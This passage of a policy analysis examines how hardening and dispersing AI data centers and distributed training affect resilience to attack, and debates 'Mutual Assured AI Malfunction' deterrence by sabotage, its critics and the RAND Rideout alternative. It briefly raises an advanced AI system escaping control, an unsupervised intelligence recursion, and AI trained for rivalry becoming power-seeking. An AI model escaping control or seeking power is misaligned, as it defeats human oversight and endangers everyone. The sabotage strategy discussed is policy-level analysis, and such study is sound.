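|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 5 | 0.8 | 20% | 4 |
| Hardened | 5 | 0.2 | 80% | 16 |
| Dispersed | 50 | 0.8 | 92% | 32 |
| Both | 50 | 0.2 | 98% | 156 |

These are averages, and the actual result could be much worse. With five unprotected campuses, there is a 33 percent chance that none survive. With fifty sites, 45 survive even if all five attacks succeed. Hardening offers no such guarantee, because nobody knows *k* until someone attacks. If the attacker has found a way past the defenses, *k* could return to 0.8 at all five hardened campuses at once. Dispersal protects less if the attacker has more weapons than the defender expected.

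Compute is spread unevenly, and a sensible attacker would strike the largest sites first. If five of the fifty sites held half the compute, the same five attacks would leave 60 percent of it intact instead of 92 percent. The five largest American campuses probably hold less than a fifth of the country's AI compute, so five attacks with *k* at 0.8 would leave at least 84 percent. The United States therefore already has much of the benefit of dispersal, even if some developers do not.

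### What hardening can and cannot protect

Cheap weapons are a reason for some hardening. Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). His comparison exaggerates what one drone can do, since several Ukrainian drones disabled only part of a much smaller Yandex site. But the cost ratio would favor the attacker even if it needed many drones, just as the ratio favored the attacker when Wohlstetter compared missiles with unprotected bombers. Hardening that leaves a site vulnerable can still be worth its price if it forces the attacker to use scarcer and more expensive weapons.

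The most complete form of hardening is building underground. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes an established but specialized business that protects computers against natural disasters and even nuclear strikes, at considerable expense. A frontier AI campus would be much harder to bury than an archive of bank records because it needs far more electricity and cooling.

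A campus also depends on outside supplies. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* lists local power, water and data links, any of which an enemy could attack instead of the buildings. Suppose hardening reduces the chance of disabling the buildings to 0.2, but an attacker can still cut off an essential outside supply with probability 0.8. The attacker will choose the supply, so *k* is effectively still 0.8. The hardening still helps, because the chips survive and the campus can restart once the supply returns.

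### Sites that fail together

Spreading compute across fifty sites gives the full benefit of dispersal only if an attacker has to strike each site separately. If the sites depend on five regional power networks, with ten sites on each, the attacker can strike the networks instead. With *k* at 0.8, five attacks then leave 20 percent of the compute working, the same as with five unprotected campuses. *N* in the formula should therefore be the number of groups of sites that can fail separately.

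Shared dependence also makes severe accidental losses more likely, even when the average loss stays the same. If each of fifty sites has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the country can expect to keep about 90 percent of its compute and will almost never lose half. If all fifty rely on one grid that has a 10 percent chance of failing, the country still keeps 90 percent on average, but it has a 10 percent chance of losing everything.

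Keeping data centers close together makes a large training job easier to run, so developers have had reason to put them on the same grid. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes an OpenAI paper on power supply as saying that the machines in such a job may fill several data centers "in the same grid". A regional blackout could stop all of them.

If every site runs the same control software, an attacker who finds a serious flaw in it might disable all of them in a single operation, however far apart they are, so that *N* is effectively 1. Dispersal therefore protects much better against missiles than against cyberattacks, unless the owner also varies the software or keeps the sites' control systems separate.

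A shared supplier usually matters after an attack, when owners try to repair the damage. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, warns that Chinese export controls on minerals could interrupt the supply of materials for AI hardware. If fifty damaged sites were all waiting for parts from one factory, they would recover no faster than five would.

### Training runs that need every site

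The formula counts surviving chips, but a conventional training run uses all its chips in lockstep. If the run needs every site at once, spreading it across more sites makes an interruption more likely. Suppose each site independently has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that every site survives is 59 percent (0.9⁵) for a run on five sites and 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) for a run on ten, although the expected share of surviving chips is 90 percent in both cases.

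The contrast is starker in the earlier example of fifty sites and five attacks. On average, 92 percent of the compute survives, but the chance that all fifty sites survive is only about 0.03 percent. An attacker who only wanted to interrupt the run would have an 80 percent chance of doing so by striking a single site.

Interruptions may do little harm, however. Developers already deal with them constantly. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's campus in Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings work as a single machine. While Meta was training its Muse Wonder models there, training was interrupted about once every 47,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Meta still kept useful work above 85 percent in the main phase of training, because a run can resume from its last saved state.

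Machines lost to an attack, unlike those lost to an ordinary fault, do not come back the same day. Suppose a 100-day run on ten equal sites permanently loses one site at the halfway point and takes a day to restart on the other nine. The remaining 50 days of work then take about 56 days, and with the restart the run finishes roughly a week late. If the run cannot continue without the lost site, perhaps because the software cannot divide the work differently, it has to wait for repairs or replacement chips. A developer that wants its run to survive an attack therefore needs many sites and the ability to continue after losing one.

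### How far developers have spread training

Developers began spreading training over several sites because they could not get enough power at one, rather than to protect the training. DCD's *Training Google's Gemini* reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model at multiple sites. Lockwood reports that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that several AI labs had already trained models across data centers.

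Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, which would give little protection against an attack on the area. It also cites a test in which Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. In November 2025 Microsoft linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the purpose is to run one complex job on a network of sites. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has 769,000 H100-equivalents and cost $24.1 billion.

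Epoch has also calculated whether lockstep training could work on a much larger scale, using a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each step would take about five seconds of computing, after which the sites would exchange their results. The volume of data is a bigger obstacle than distance, because a signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, but each link would need 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen training by at most 5 percent.

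That seems a small drawback for dispersal, but the calculation assumes that everything works. If each of the 23 sites had an independent 0.9 chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all of them survived would be only about 9 percent. Epoch acknowledges that long links add points of failure, and it expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them.

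Google has tested a training method that removes much of this fragility. In DiLoCo, an earlier Google method, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of a model for many steps before combining what they have learned, but every group has to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this wait. A central program, the synchronizer, collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends the result back. If a group fails, the others continue, and the failed group can catch up when it returns.

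The team simulated a system of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, which meant more than one failure a minute. With the chips split into eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its capacity on useful work. The figure for conventional training was 27 percent, or 58 percent if it could regroup around failed chips. The 58 percent figure is the fairer comparison, since leading developers already have software that regroups. Models with up to 9 billion weights trained by the grouped method scored about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones.

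*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can roughly provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over the same kind of link. In other tests, the team removed whole groups, and training continued without them.

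This is the closest public evidence on how a training run might survive the loss of a campus, but it is far from proof. The largest frontier models have at least a hundred times as many weights. Most of the simulated failures affected scattered chips that soon came back, but an attack might remove a quarter of the chips for a year. The synchronizer is also a shared point of failure, though it needs only ordinary processors, so an owner could probably keep a spare elsewhere. Each group also holds a recent copy of the model from which to restart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* instead requires only approximate agreement between the groups, so that delays and failures slow training gradually, but it was tested only on models with up to about a billion weights.

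Estimates of how much efficiency is lost by splitting up a training run disagree. Using results for the older version of DiLoCo, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that a run split among eight groups needed 1.5 times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result, and that one split among 10,000 groups might need six times as much. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups. Both could be right, because test scores may be too coarse to reveal a loss of a third of the compute. Either way, splitting a run among a handful of large sites is much more promising than splitting it among thousands of small ones. The biggest models that volunteers and startups had trained over the internet by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models.

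Chinese developers have a particular interest in such methods because their sites are smaller. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a test of a way to reduce the delays caused by slow links, using 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips in three data centers. The test was tiny compared with Microsoft's network.

Changes in how developers train models also make dispersal easier. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score best. Different sites can generate these attempts separately, using a version of the model that is a few training steps out of date. The startup Prime Intellect has used more than 800 machines this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights. As this work takes up more of the compute, less of a developer's training depends on every site running at once.

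### Dispersal needs spare capacity

A company that uses all its chips all the time loses work whenever it loses a site, however many other sites it has. To keep working at full strength it needs spare capacity, and dispersal greatly reduces how much. If an attacker disables *L* of *N* equal sites, the owner can continue at full strength only if it had built at least *N*/(*N* − *L*) times as much compute as it needed. For an attack that disables four sites, that means about 9 percent extra for an owner with fifty sites and five times as much as it needs for an owner with five.

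Amazon's Gulf customers could rely on spare capacity in other regions, but spare AI capacity is harder to maintain because AI chips are expensive and in high demand. Keeping 8 percent of a site like Fairwater Atlanta idle would tie up about $1.9 billion. Commercial pressure also tends to reduce redundancy within sites. Converge Digest describes a new design that saves money by leaving out the usual duplicate power feeds to racks of AI chips.

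Chips doing work that can wait are a cheaper form of spare capacity. A developer that uses a fifth of its chips to run experiments or serve free users can stop that work in an emergency and move more important jobs to those chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network built to shift different kinds of AI work among the Fairwater sites to keep the chips busy. The same ability would help after an attack if the surviving sites have the data and software they need.

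Google's experiments suggest that a training run could also add borrowed chips without stopping. When Google temporarily quadrupled the compute available to a small model, Decoupled DiLoCo cut total training time by 38 percent, while conventional training, which had to stop and reorganize, cut it by 20 percent. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips that ran at different speeds. This would make reserves of older chips more useful, although the method would not by itself let a developer mix chips from different manufacturers.

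### From small attacks to large ones

Protection changes the kind of attack that is worth making. In the first example, four attacks could halve the compute of a country with five unprotected campuses. Hardening raises the number to 16 and dispersal to 32. A small team of saboteurs might manage four attacks without revealing who sent them, but 32 would look like a military campaign.

Suppose each attack has a 5 percent chance of exposing the government behind it. After four attacks, the chance that at least one has done so is 19 percent. After 16 it is 56 percent, and after 32 it is 81 percent. If the sites are both hardened and dispersed, the 156 attacks required make exposure almost certain. Protection can therefore deter a government that would accept sabotage but not open war. (Deterrence by sabotage, as in MAIM, needs some small attacks to remain effective.)

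How much hardening and dispersal help depends on the attacker. The Modern War Institute expects Russia to consider gray-zone attacks (hostile acts short of open war) on data centers in northern Europe, and thinks terrorist groups will see data centers as symbols of the West. These measures should work well against both, since Russia would want to avoid a war with NATO and terrorists have few resources. They do less against a state already at war, which has little reason to hide its role and can keep attacking the same sites for months.

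An attacker might also turn from destruction to theft, which dispersal can make easier if more sites hold a copy of the model's weights. If each site had a 1 percent chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5 percent with five sites and 39 percent with fifty. An owner can limit this risk by keeping the most valuable models at a few sites, but then has fewer places to run them after an attack.

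Hardening and dispersal are likely to make any attack that still occurs deadlier. Larger weapons, attacks on shared power supplies and attempts to overcome air defenses all endanger people nearby. If each attack killed three people on average, a campaign to halve the compute would kill 12 people at the five unprotected campuses and 96 at the fifty dispersed sites. Dispersal would then reduce expected deaths only if it made such a campaign more than eight times less likely.

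It might well do that between nuclear powers, where an open attack is very dangerous for the attacker. But the deaths at the sites would probably be the smaller part of the harm. A government that discovered four acts of sabotage could investigate for weeks and respond with sabotage of its own. If missiles were hitting 32 sites across its territory, it would have to decide within hours whether a general war had begun.

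## Does deterrence by sabotage need AI projects to stay vulnerable?

Protecting an AI project rules out small, deniable attacks before large ones, and the best-known plan for restraining an AI race relies on the small ones. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published the plan in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and this is supposed to deter it from trying.

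### How the threat is meant to work

The case for deterrence by sabotage starts from a state's fear of being overtaken by a rival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They say it might even be able to destroy a nuclear-armed rival without suffering retaliation, and that no promise of peaceful use would reassure that rival.

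Rivals also have the means to act. The campuses are exposed, most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A recursion might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It might also leave nobody in control of the resulting systems, which would alarm the developer's allies as well as its enemies.

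*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a worried government would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and attack data centers physically only if these failed. The paper claims that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, whether or not they have adopted it as a policy, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. It also advises governments to put large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

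The paper compares defenses around an AI project to anti-missile systems. A country whose training campus was safe from attack might think it could finish building superintelligence whatever its rivals did, just as a country with shielded cities might think it could survive a war. Just as Cold War deterrence required exposed cities and protected weapons, MAIM therefore requires that AI projects stay exposed and that the hackers, agents and missiles threatening them survive.

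The analogy with Cold War cities is imperfect. The threat of losing cities deterred attack, whereas an AI project has to stay exposed so that a rival can destroy the project itself if it becomes dangerous, as Israel tried to do with the reactor at Osirak. The 1972 treaty on missile defense was also less strict than the analogy suggests, since it let each country defend two sites, later reduced to one. A comparable rule for data centers could allow enough protection to stop terrorists or a few cheap drones.

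### If one state protects its project, or both do

A small calculation shows how much vulnerability MAIM needs. Let *q* be the chance that rivals stop a bid for dominance, and *G* the bidder's gain if they do not. Let *D* be the bidder's loss if they do, compared with never having tried. The bid is worth making when

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *D*

Sabotage therefore deters the bid only if *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *D*). If *G* is 100 and *D* is 40, sabotage has to work more than 71 percent of the time. That is hard to achieve because rivals must notice the bid in time, decide to act and then succeed. If each step is 90 percent likely, *q* is 0.73, which is just enough. If each is 85 percent likely, *q* is 0.61 and the bid is worth making.

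Suppose sabotage would stop an exposed project 80 percent of the time and a protected one 10 percent of the time. The table shows the value of a bid to each of two states if the other holds back, with the same *G* and *D* as before.

| | Value to A | Value to B | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exposed | −12 | −12 | Neither bids |
| Both protected | 86 | 86 | Both race |
| Only A protected | 86 | −12 | A can race and B probably cannot stop it |

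When both sides' compute is protected, neither gains much by attacking the other's, so a crisis may pass more calmly. But neither can hold the other back, so the race speeds up. Protection on both sides would thus improve crisis stability but reduce arms-race stability. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a hardened, secretive race to bring panic and escalation too, presumably because a frightened government that could not reach its rival's project would look for something else to attack.

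State B is worst off when only A is protected. If B would lose 100 units from a successful bid by A, its expected loss is 90 whenever A decides to try. A may not plan to try, but B cannot enforce A's restraint. B could accept the risk, try to steal A's models, or threaten something that A values more than its data centers.

China would be more vulnerable than the United States even if their campuses were equally exposed, because American companies can replace lost chips more easily. The same physical damage would hold back a Chinese project for longer, so the two countries could be closer to the third row of the table than the first.

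Sabotage also has to be repeatable, because a determined country could soon replace the compute it lost in one round of attacks. Suppose a country's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, and an attack spares the chip factories and the campuses under construction. A country that lost half its compute would regain its old total in about four months. One that lost 90 percent would need about six and a half months, and after two years it would be less than a month behind its original schedule. Even so, a six-month delay could matter a great deal near the end of a close race.

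AI projects may also become less vulnerable without deliberate hardening, as developers learn to spread training over distant sites. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, who defends the plan, suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralized to preserve the threat. The United States and China would then be deliberately giving up a cheap form of protection that also guards against earthquakes and terrorists.

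In one respect, MAIM needs less symmetry than its name implies. Russia has little frontier compute to lose, so it could sabotage an American or Chinese project without fearing the same in return. Oscar Delaney suggests in an essay for IAPS that Russia may have more reason to do this than China. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If they are right, hardening an American campus could remove Russia's milder options and leave it with preventive war.

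### Would governments carry out the threat?

Delaney breaks MAIM into three premises, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney thinks this is about 70 percent likely.
2. If China expects that, it will sabotage American AI severely enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent).
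3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM will slow AI down. That chance would be 39 percent if each estimate were 10 points higher, and 15 percent if each were 10 points lower.

Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, but protecting AI projects from sabotage would weaken two of them together. The United States might keep racing if it could continue training underground or across many sites, and China would be less willing to attack if it foresaw this. If the second estimate fell to 40 percent and the third to 30 percent, the combined chance would drop to about 8 percent.

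On the first premise, Delaney notes that influential figures in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not see the danger in time. On the second, China might prefer to copy American models, as Karl Mueller has also argued. On the third, American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but leaders might see giving in to sabotage as weakness. They might also dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

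Wildeford and Delaney also thought that governments were unlikely to treat a training run as grounds for war, because training AI was normal and firing missiles at data centers was unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change when strategic conditions do, and that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little persuasion to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, since that is already their job.

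Events in 2026 give this reply only limited support, because the states that attacked data centers were already at war and the CNAS paper only proposed planning for strikes in an extreme case. Governments may be preparing to sabotage AI projects, but it seems less likely that the leading powers would attack each other's data centers in peacetime.

Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the claim that they should. Whether they should depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much better or worse a future dominated by the United States would be than one shared with China. People who disagree about these questions should give opposite advice about data centers.

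Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race would build data centers in remote places, away from essential civilian and military sites, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of what was happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. A supporter of the race would instead harden data centers, develop ways to spread training across sites, and promise severe retaliation for sabotage. Both could support research on AI safety and on verifying agreements.

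### What nuclear deterrence has that sabotage lacks

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that, in their view, make nuclear deterrence work.

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack clearly crosses a line | AI advances gradually, with no obvious line to cross |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge its power |
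| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers hide their identity |
| The means of retaliation survive | Nobody knows what would survive an advanced AI attack |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Developers may move or rebuild a damaged project |
| Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | An advanced AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Few governments yet think in these terms |

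Hendrycks and Khoja find most comparisons between MAIM and nuclear deterrence unhelpful. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practicing MAIM would disrupt a rival's AI project before it became dangerous. Their example is the series of attacks on Iran's nuclear program. They call such disruption preemption, but it is prevention, because the rival need not be about to attack anyone.

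Their reply answers the fourth row. Sabotage does not require anyone's AI project to survive a first strike, since a country can have excellent hackers and missiles without a single training campus. The reply does not answer the fifth row, because the threat of sabotage still has to work, and hardening AI projects or spreading them widely would make it fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage discourages a bid whether or not the victim could trace the attack. That seems right, and secrecy makes the threat easier to carry out. But they also want states to signal growing alarm by escalating from mild to harsher sabotage. A developer whose chips keep failing for no clear reason may blame a supplier or the wrong country. The saboteur can claim responsibility privately, but it then loses much of the safety that secrecy gave it.

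The objection that deterrence by sabotage lacks a red line has drawn the most replies. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid.

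Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite conclusion from the same American policy. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy suggested that the United States might respond to a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project. If a vague threat is enough to protect the power grid, it may also protect AI projects, and then MAIM fails. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a state facing permanent domination would take risks it would never take just to cause a blackout. The argument would then depend on how frightened the saboteur was, rather than on how clear the threats were.

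David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, doubts that a recursion would leave time to respond, because it might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years, and that if those are wrong, inspections could let states commit to an earlier red line with a wider margin. But an earlier line would also forbid work that looks more like ordinary AI development, so states would find it harder to agree on. It is also uncertain how well outsiders could observe any of this.

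### Can sabotage deter, and would it lead to war?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question whether fear of sabotage would stop anyone. They argue that a state that halts its program ends up about as badly off as one whose program is sabotaged, because both lose the program. In the calculation above, this makes *D* very small. If *D* is 5 instead of 40, sabotage must succeed more than 95 percent of the time before giving up becomes the better choice. Abecassis likewise doubts that sabotage would hurt a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

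Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats against especially risky methods, such as recursion, might push the state toward safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it hardened its project and ignored repeated warnings, other governments would know what it intended and could consider "sober next steps".

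Once an AI project is too well protected to sabotage, a rival can only accept the outcome or threaten something other than the project, such as the host country's economy or armed forces. These threats would be ordinary coercion between great powers. They could work against a hardened project, but they would also bring in the dangers that the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder were supposed to avoid.

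The point about wasted money is stronger. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on a campus is worse off if sabotage stops the project halfway than if it had never started, so *D* is not zero. Investors might also hesitate to pay for a second attempt. But even $100 billion is a small deterrent to a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds.

Rehman and colleagues also warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree but blame the AI race itself, since frightened governments would be tempted to attack even if no one had written about MAIM. They say their proposals for agreed steps, clearer red lines and inspections would turn disorganized fear into something more predictable. They argue that voluntary promises to stop would not be enough for wary rivals, because an agreement needs some means of detecting and stopping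 violations.

This is a fair point about agreements, but it does not quite answer the objection. Even if governments would be tempted to attack anyway, MAIM's advice could make them more likely to do so. Talks about escalation would probably reduce that risk, but detailed plans for attacking foreign campuses, and a policy of leaving one's own exposed, could make an attack quicker to order and more likely to work. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger.

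*Superintelligence Strategy* also needs threats that are credible without making war likely, which may be hard to achieve. Burdette and Demelash judged preventive war over AI unlikely because leaders would have to hold several extreme beliefs at once. If they are right, threats near the top of MAIM's escalation ladder are hard to believe. The threats would become credible if leaders did come to hold those beliefs, but war would then be a serious danger.

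The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage in response can be self-defense. But the country that is attacked decides how to respond, and few governments would accept that their companies' training runs had provoked the attack.

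*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes an AI race but also criticizes MAIM. MAIM works only if the key decision-makers believe in it, so there is always a danger that someone with authority misunderstands the rules and sets off a nuclear crisis. Better chips and algorithms will also probably make any such arrangement temporary. The paper accepts that a race would raise the risk of escalation too, so its argument does not favor racing over deterrence.

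Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM can hold off a destabilizing bid for some years, until states have arrangements they can verify more reliably. *Against racing to AGI* questions the value of even those years. To compete under mutual threat, each side would want AI systems that strongly favored it and helped to police its rival. Training systems for that role might make them more inclined to seek power, and so more dangerous to everyone. That would undercut a main reason to slow down, which is to give researchers more time to make AI safe.

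Hendrycks and Khoja argue that their plan can develop from unilateral threats into verified agreements. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, instead begins with an agreement. In it, Thomas Larsen and colleagues recommend that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". According to a forum post on the scenario, either country could destroy the other's compute if it was willing to lose its own.

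Unlike MAIM, this arrangement would treat data centers partly as hostages. Dave Friedman objects that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he also criticizes a proposal to put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, because Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own. Russia and Ukraine's recent attacks on each other support his first objection, since having exposed data centers restrained neither side. Their example is less relevant to two countries that are at peace, have made a deal and can inspect each other's sites.

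### Stability through resilience

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote RAND's critique of MAIM, later co-wrote an alternative with Frelinger, the AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026. They see the main danger as an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

The strategy combines a more resilient AI industry with ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give America's rivals. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict, avoid disrupting American technological progress and keep as many options open as possible. They do not try to restrict the pace of AI development. Michael Mazarr, who also co-wrote the critique, has separately proposed combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

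An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), gives more detail, though it is a weak, second-hand source. The measures it lists include hardening, spare capacity, dispersal, protection for key staff, and two new government bodies, one to watch foreign AI and one to organize the response. According to the review, the strategy rejects attacks on AI infrastructure because they could cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent, and says states probably couldn't tell when a rival was close to AGI.

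The same review argues that the strategy may fail if AI rapidly improves itself. A country could keep its missiles, data centers and power grid working and still fall further behind every week, so getting through the transition would only postpone its defeat. The review also suggests that the strategy probably has greater drawbacks than its advocates think, because spending on protection and spare capacity could slow innovation.

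The two camps disagree mainly about the issue raised in the first criticism. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else within months, the case for stopping it early would be strong. If nuclear weapons and other defenses would still work, as James Fearon expects, MAIM risks a war to prevent a much smaller loss. Fearon's view seems more plausible for the first months or years after a breakthrough, since armies take time to build and test new weapons. The outcome after ten years of a growing lead is less certain.

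One part of Rideout weakens MAIM and the other strengthens it. Hardening a training campus makes sabotage less likely to succeed, which lowers *q*. Better defenses against AI-enabled weapons reduce what a rival can gain from winning the race, which lowers *G*. If such defenses cut *G* from 100 to 30 while *D* stays at 40, sabotage has to work only 43 percent of the time to deter a bid, instead of 71 percent. A supporter of MAIM should therefore welcome secure nuclear command systems, shelters for aircraft and better defenses against cyberattacks on the power grid.

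### Protecting services while leaving training exposed

A country might try to combine the two plans by protecting the AI that its hospitals, banks and armed forces need every day while leaving its largest training campuses exposed. Rivals could still stop a bid for superintelligence, but an attack would do less harm to civilians and would not weaken the country's defenses. MAIM's advice to build in remote places would already achieve part of this.

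The separation is easy in some cases. A hospital can keep paper records and staff who can work without AI. A military base can run finished models on a modest number of protected chips. Neither measure helps much with training a frontier model.

Large collections of chips are harder to separate by use, because the same chips can often both train a model and run it. Suppose a frontier training run needs 1.5 million chips for three months, or 4.5 million chip-months. A country that protected 2 million chips for essential services could use them to complete the run in a little over two months. If it protected only 200,000, the run would take almost two years, and the result would probably be out of date by then. Whether a protected reserve threatens a rival therefore depends heavily on the reserve's size, which the rival would need some way to check.

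Even a limit on training would leave out much of what MAIM is supposed to prevent. A recursion would need large experiments, but it would also need many AI researchers, which are finished models running on chips. A protected system that could serve millions of customers could run a great many of these researchers. Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate training a model from running one, since much of its computing goes into running a model.

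Separation is even harder because a company may train a new model on the same campus that serves customers with an old one. A rival that attacked the campus to stop the training would also interrupt those services, as Ukraine did when it hit Yandex's data centers. Dedicated training campuses would reduce this problem, but their owners would lose some flexibility and have to buy more chips.

Rideout and MAIM conflict directly over those campuses. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disruption to American AI progress, whereas MAIM depends on rivals being able to disrupt it. A government could still adopt most of Rideout while leaving the largest training sites without special protection, but it would give up one of Rideout's stated aims.

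Cybersecurity would be the hardest defense to apply selectively. A developer has good reason to keep criminals, terrorists and foreign spies away from its most powerful models, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors. But the controls that stop a thief from copying a model can also stop a foreign government from covertly sabotaging its training. If companies improve their cybersecurity while their campuses remain vulnerable to missiles, they will rule out the mildest forms of sabotage but not the most dangerous ones.

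## Why might a rival read hardening as preparation for a race?

Better security at a training campus keeps out both criminals and a rival's saboteurs, so the rival cannot tell from the security alone which of them the owner was worried about. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of this kind of problem. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but a country's defenses can alarm other countries. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

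The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If defense has the advantage, a state can wait to see what its neighbors intend. If outsiders can tell the difference, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and an aggressor reveals its plans by what it builds. The two variables produce four possible combinations.

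| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first. | A milder dilemma. States can all be fairly secure if none demands too much. |
| **Measures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

Jervis placed most of history in the milder dilemma and thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world. But Europe's leaders had misunderstood their own weapons, which favored defense. Jervis thought they could have lived in the doubly stable world if they had known this.

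### Where AI compute fits

The largest American and Chinese training campuses currently fall under the milder form of the security dilemma, in which defense has the advantage but outsiders cannot easily tell what a protective measure is for.

Defense has the advantage in Jervis's sense even though cheap drones can disable a data center. His variable concerns the security of states, and a state can lose a data center without losing a war. Jervis treated nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because both sides can have secure retaliatory forces at once and neither has to respond quickly when the other builds more weapons. The United States and China are in that position, so if one of them starts hardening a data center, the other has time to find out why.

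That would change if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. It might change even if leaders only believed it could, since the governments of 1914 acted on a mistaken belief about whether technology favored attack or defense.

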